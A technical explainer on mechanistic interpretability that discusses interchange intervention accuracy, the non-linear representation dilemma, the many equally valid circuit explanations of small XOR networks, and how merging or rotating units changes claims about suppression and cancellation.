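An interchange intervention is activation patching in which a proposed algorithm predicts the result. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these interventions for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

Here are two networks that both add perfectly. In each, we align L with S and M with w.

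| | L | M | Output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | a + b | c | L + M | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| Second network | a | b + c | L + M | 4 + 8 = 12 |

The first network passes on every pair of inputs. The second agrees with the algorithm only if both inputs have the same middle number. If the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, the second network's IIA for swaps of S is 10%, even though its answers without swaps are always right. IIA can therefore detect differences between networks that ordinary accuracy can't.

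### Maps that can match anything

The translation between activations and variables doesn't have to be simple, and this turns out to be a serious weakness. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if it can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. (The restriction to interventions that swap in values from other runs still applies.)

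Their proof also assumes that there are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, which is true of text. Every layer must give different activations for different inputs, and for each possible output it must have some state that leads to that output. The network must also be large enough to provide separate units for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Roughly, if every input has its own activation vector, a complex enough map can identify the input from the vector and calculate what value the algorithm's variable should have. After the swap, the map can choose a new vector that makes the rest of the network produce the required output. The map then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributed to the network.

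Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity to see whether this happens in practice. One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With a complex map, a small network with random weights reached an IIA of over 80%.

They also used the IOI task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one internal variable recorded the order of the names. The complex maps gave perfect alignment at every model size before any training, when the models couldn't do the task at all. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but its IIA under the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout training.

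These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. But IIA was low when the test sentences used names that weren't in the maps' training data. The maps had learned something about the particular names in that data, so testing on new names is an obvious safeguard.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Non-uniqueness also appears without such complex maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list its possible circuits and test each one.

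They first looked for circuits that computed XOR with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. The same neuron can often be labelled in more than one way. If its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on, a cut-off of 0.5 makes it an OR gate and a cut-off of 1.5 makes it an AND gate. Each label only has to be consistent with the labels of the neurons before and after it. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

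They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

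Some of these explanations would probably fail stricter tests, since the search removed everything outside a circuit at once and so could miss cancelling pairs. Others may be compatible. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network with redundant parts could run it in both. Yavuz found separate sets of neurons that each change an answer, which also suggests that more than one location can be correct.

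Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might accept any explanation that works. This is reasonable as long as the explanations agree on the effects of the changes that person plans to make. If they disagree, an experiment can rule out at least one.

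### Restricting the maps or grouping the explanations

One response is to allow only linear maps, on the theory that networks store concepts as directions. The results from the 410-million-parameter model partly support this, because its IIA under a linear map rose roughly as its ability to do the task improved. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the intuition, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

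A third adding network shows that even a perfect linear match can mislead. Let its hidden units be P = a + b + c and Q = a + b − c, and let the output be P. The network adds all three numbers in one step, and Q has no effect on the output. But S equals (P + Q)/2 and w equals (P − Q)/2, so we can use S and w as our variables. On [1, 3, 5], P is 9 and Q is −1. Swapping in S = 9 changes P to 14 and Q to 4, so the output is 14, as the algorithm predicts.

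The same swap works for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%. Checking for unnatural states wouldn't help, because the input [4, 5, 5] produces exactly P = 14 and Q = 4. Ablating Q would show that deleting it leaves every output unchanged but makes it impossible to recover S from the hidden layer, so researchers need to test an alignment with ordinary ablations as well as swaps.

Some explanations fail whatever map we use. For example, a network can compute the XOR of a and b by adding two hidden units, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). Both units are 0 when the inputs are both 0 and when they are both 1. No map can recover "a OR b" from that layer, since OR is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Geiger and colleagues note that an alignment fails when identical activations would need different high-level values. The theorem avoids such cases by assuming that every layer keeps all the information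 about the input. A layer that discards information limits which algorithms can match the network.

A different response is to treat some explanations as equivalent. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are the same if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this idea to test whether two models work the same way, without first having to say how either one works:

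1. They make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged.
2. They check whether each model's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model, allowing for a linear transformation.
3. They calculate a score that is 0 if a model always resembles its own variant more and 1 if there is no difference on average.

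They tried this on networks that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Different sorting solutions averaged a score of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with counting solutions. On the IOI task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

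The method can show that interpreting a small model will also help with a large one. It doesn't help us choose between the 45,543 explanations of a single network, because it compares models, not explanations. It also relies on someone having found the whole circuit. If a backup or a cancelling pair lies outside the supposed circuit, changes meant to be harmless might alter how the model works. Comparing activations by linear transformation also brings back the assumption that linear maps are the right ones.

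### What merging units does to suppression

If several sets of variables are acceptable, we need to know whether a claim such as "this unit suppresses that one" would still be true in another set. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several into one, and treating several values of a variable as the same. Each of these operations can remove a suppressing relation.

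If we leave D out of the causal graph of A, D and E, A connects directly to E and excites it. The graph no longer shows double prevention, but E depends on A exactly as before. In the network with Y = P₁ + P₂ − P₃, we can also merge the promoter P₂ with its canceller P₃ and record only their combined output. The merged unit always outputs 0 and seems to do nothing. That description is accurate if we only remove both together, but we can't use it to predict that removing P₂ alone makes Y zero.

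Geiger and colleagues give a less obvious example, a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

- Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- Y₃ = x₁ + x₂
- Z = (Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃) / 2

On the input (5, 3), the three units have the values 2, 0 and 8, so Z is 5. The first input keeps Y₂ off, and the second partly suppresses Y₁. In the simplified version, Geiger and colleagues replace Y₁ and Y₂ with one yes-or-no variable for whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. Z is x₁ if the answer is yes and x₂ if it is no, and this version has no inhibition.

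The simplified version finds the right maximum for every input, and Geiger and colleagues present it as a causal abstraction of the network. But it fails an interchange intervention. If we keep the input (5, 3) but take the merged variable from the input (3, 5), the simplified version predicts 3, because the answer to whether the first number is larger is now no. In the network, Y₁ becomes 0 and Y₂ becomes 2, so Z is (0 + 2 + 8) / 2 = 5. The network uses only the sum of Y₁ and Y₂, which is the size of the difference between the numbers and doesn't depend on which one is larger.

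Merging the two units into G = Y₁ + Y₂ does pass the test. G hides the silencing of Y₂, but a cancellation remains. If x₂ rises from 3 to 4, G falls by 1 and Y₃ rises by 1, so Z stays at 5. In the yes-or-no version, x₂ would have had no influence on Z. A correct merge can therefore hide what happens inside the merged unit, but it must preserve the result of every intervention we can still describe in the new variables.

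Rotating the variables can create a cancellation as well as hide one. In the copying network with x = 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1). We can describe this state by its three neurons, or we can replace the first two with the perpendicular directions h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂.

| Description | Contributions to the output | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons h₁, h₂, h₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Two new directions and h₃ | 1, −1, 1 | 1 |

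The first description has a dormant unit and no cancellation, while the second has a promoter and a canceller but nothing dormant. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the computation x − x + x, which copies x in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that the layer-8 MLP might similarly contain two signals that cancel, but consider this unlikely. They found the same kind of direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the direction depends little on what the layer learned.

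The way a network computes its quantities gives some reason to prefer one description of them over others. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so whether a ReLU neuron is off doesn't depend on how we choose to describe the layer. The residual stream mostly lacks such natural units, so a claim that two directions in it cancel may hold only for that choice of directions.

Attention heads are an intermediate case. The model computes each head's output separately, so rotating the residual stream can't remove the opposition between the name movers and head 10.7, although merging them into one unit can. The merged unit would promote the right name a little less strongly than the name movers do alone. A researcher could use it to predict the model's answers just as well, but not to predict that ablating head 10.7 raises the logit difference.
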